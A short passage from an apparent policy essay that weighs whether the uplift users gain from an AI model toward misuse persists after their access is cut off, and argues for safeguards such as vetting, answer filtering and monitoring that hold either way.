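The argument against basing policy on this distinction is that nobody has measured it for misuse, so people can assume whatever suits them. A company that wants to release a model widely has a reason to believe that users will keep nothing after a ban, while an official who wants to restrict the model has a reason to believe the opposite. Each could cite experiments from education, where some people learned less with AI and others learned more. The tenfold difference in costs is also only a guess, and the balance could change if vetting kept many scientists from useful work.

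Companies that assume gains disappear when access ends might weaken the checks that prevent lasting harm. Assuming instead that gains always last might lead them to neglect monitoring that could still stop an attack, and to keep biologists away from useful models for years.

Until better evidence exists, the safest policy is one that doesn't depend on whether uplift lasts after access ends. For the most dangerous capabilities, that means checking people before giving them access, filtering answers and monitoring what users do afterwards. For less dangerous ones, companies could rely more on controls they can easily reverse, and set a date for reviewing them. A regulator could also require evidence before a company relaxes its early checks. It could accept bans as the main safeguard only if a trial had shown that the retained gain was below a margin agreed in advance, and that people who lost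 access to the model could not do nearly as well with another one.
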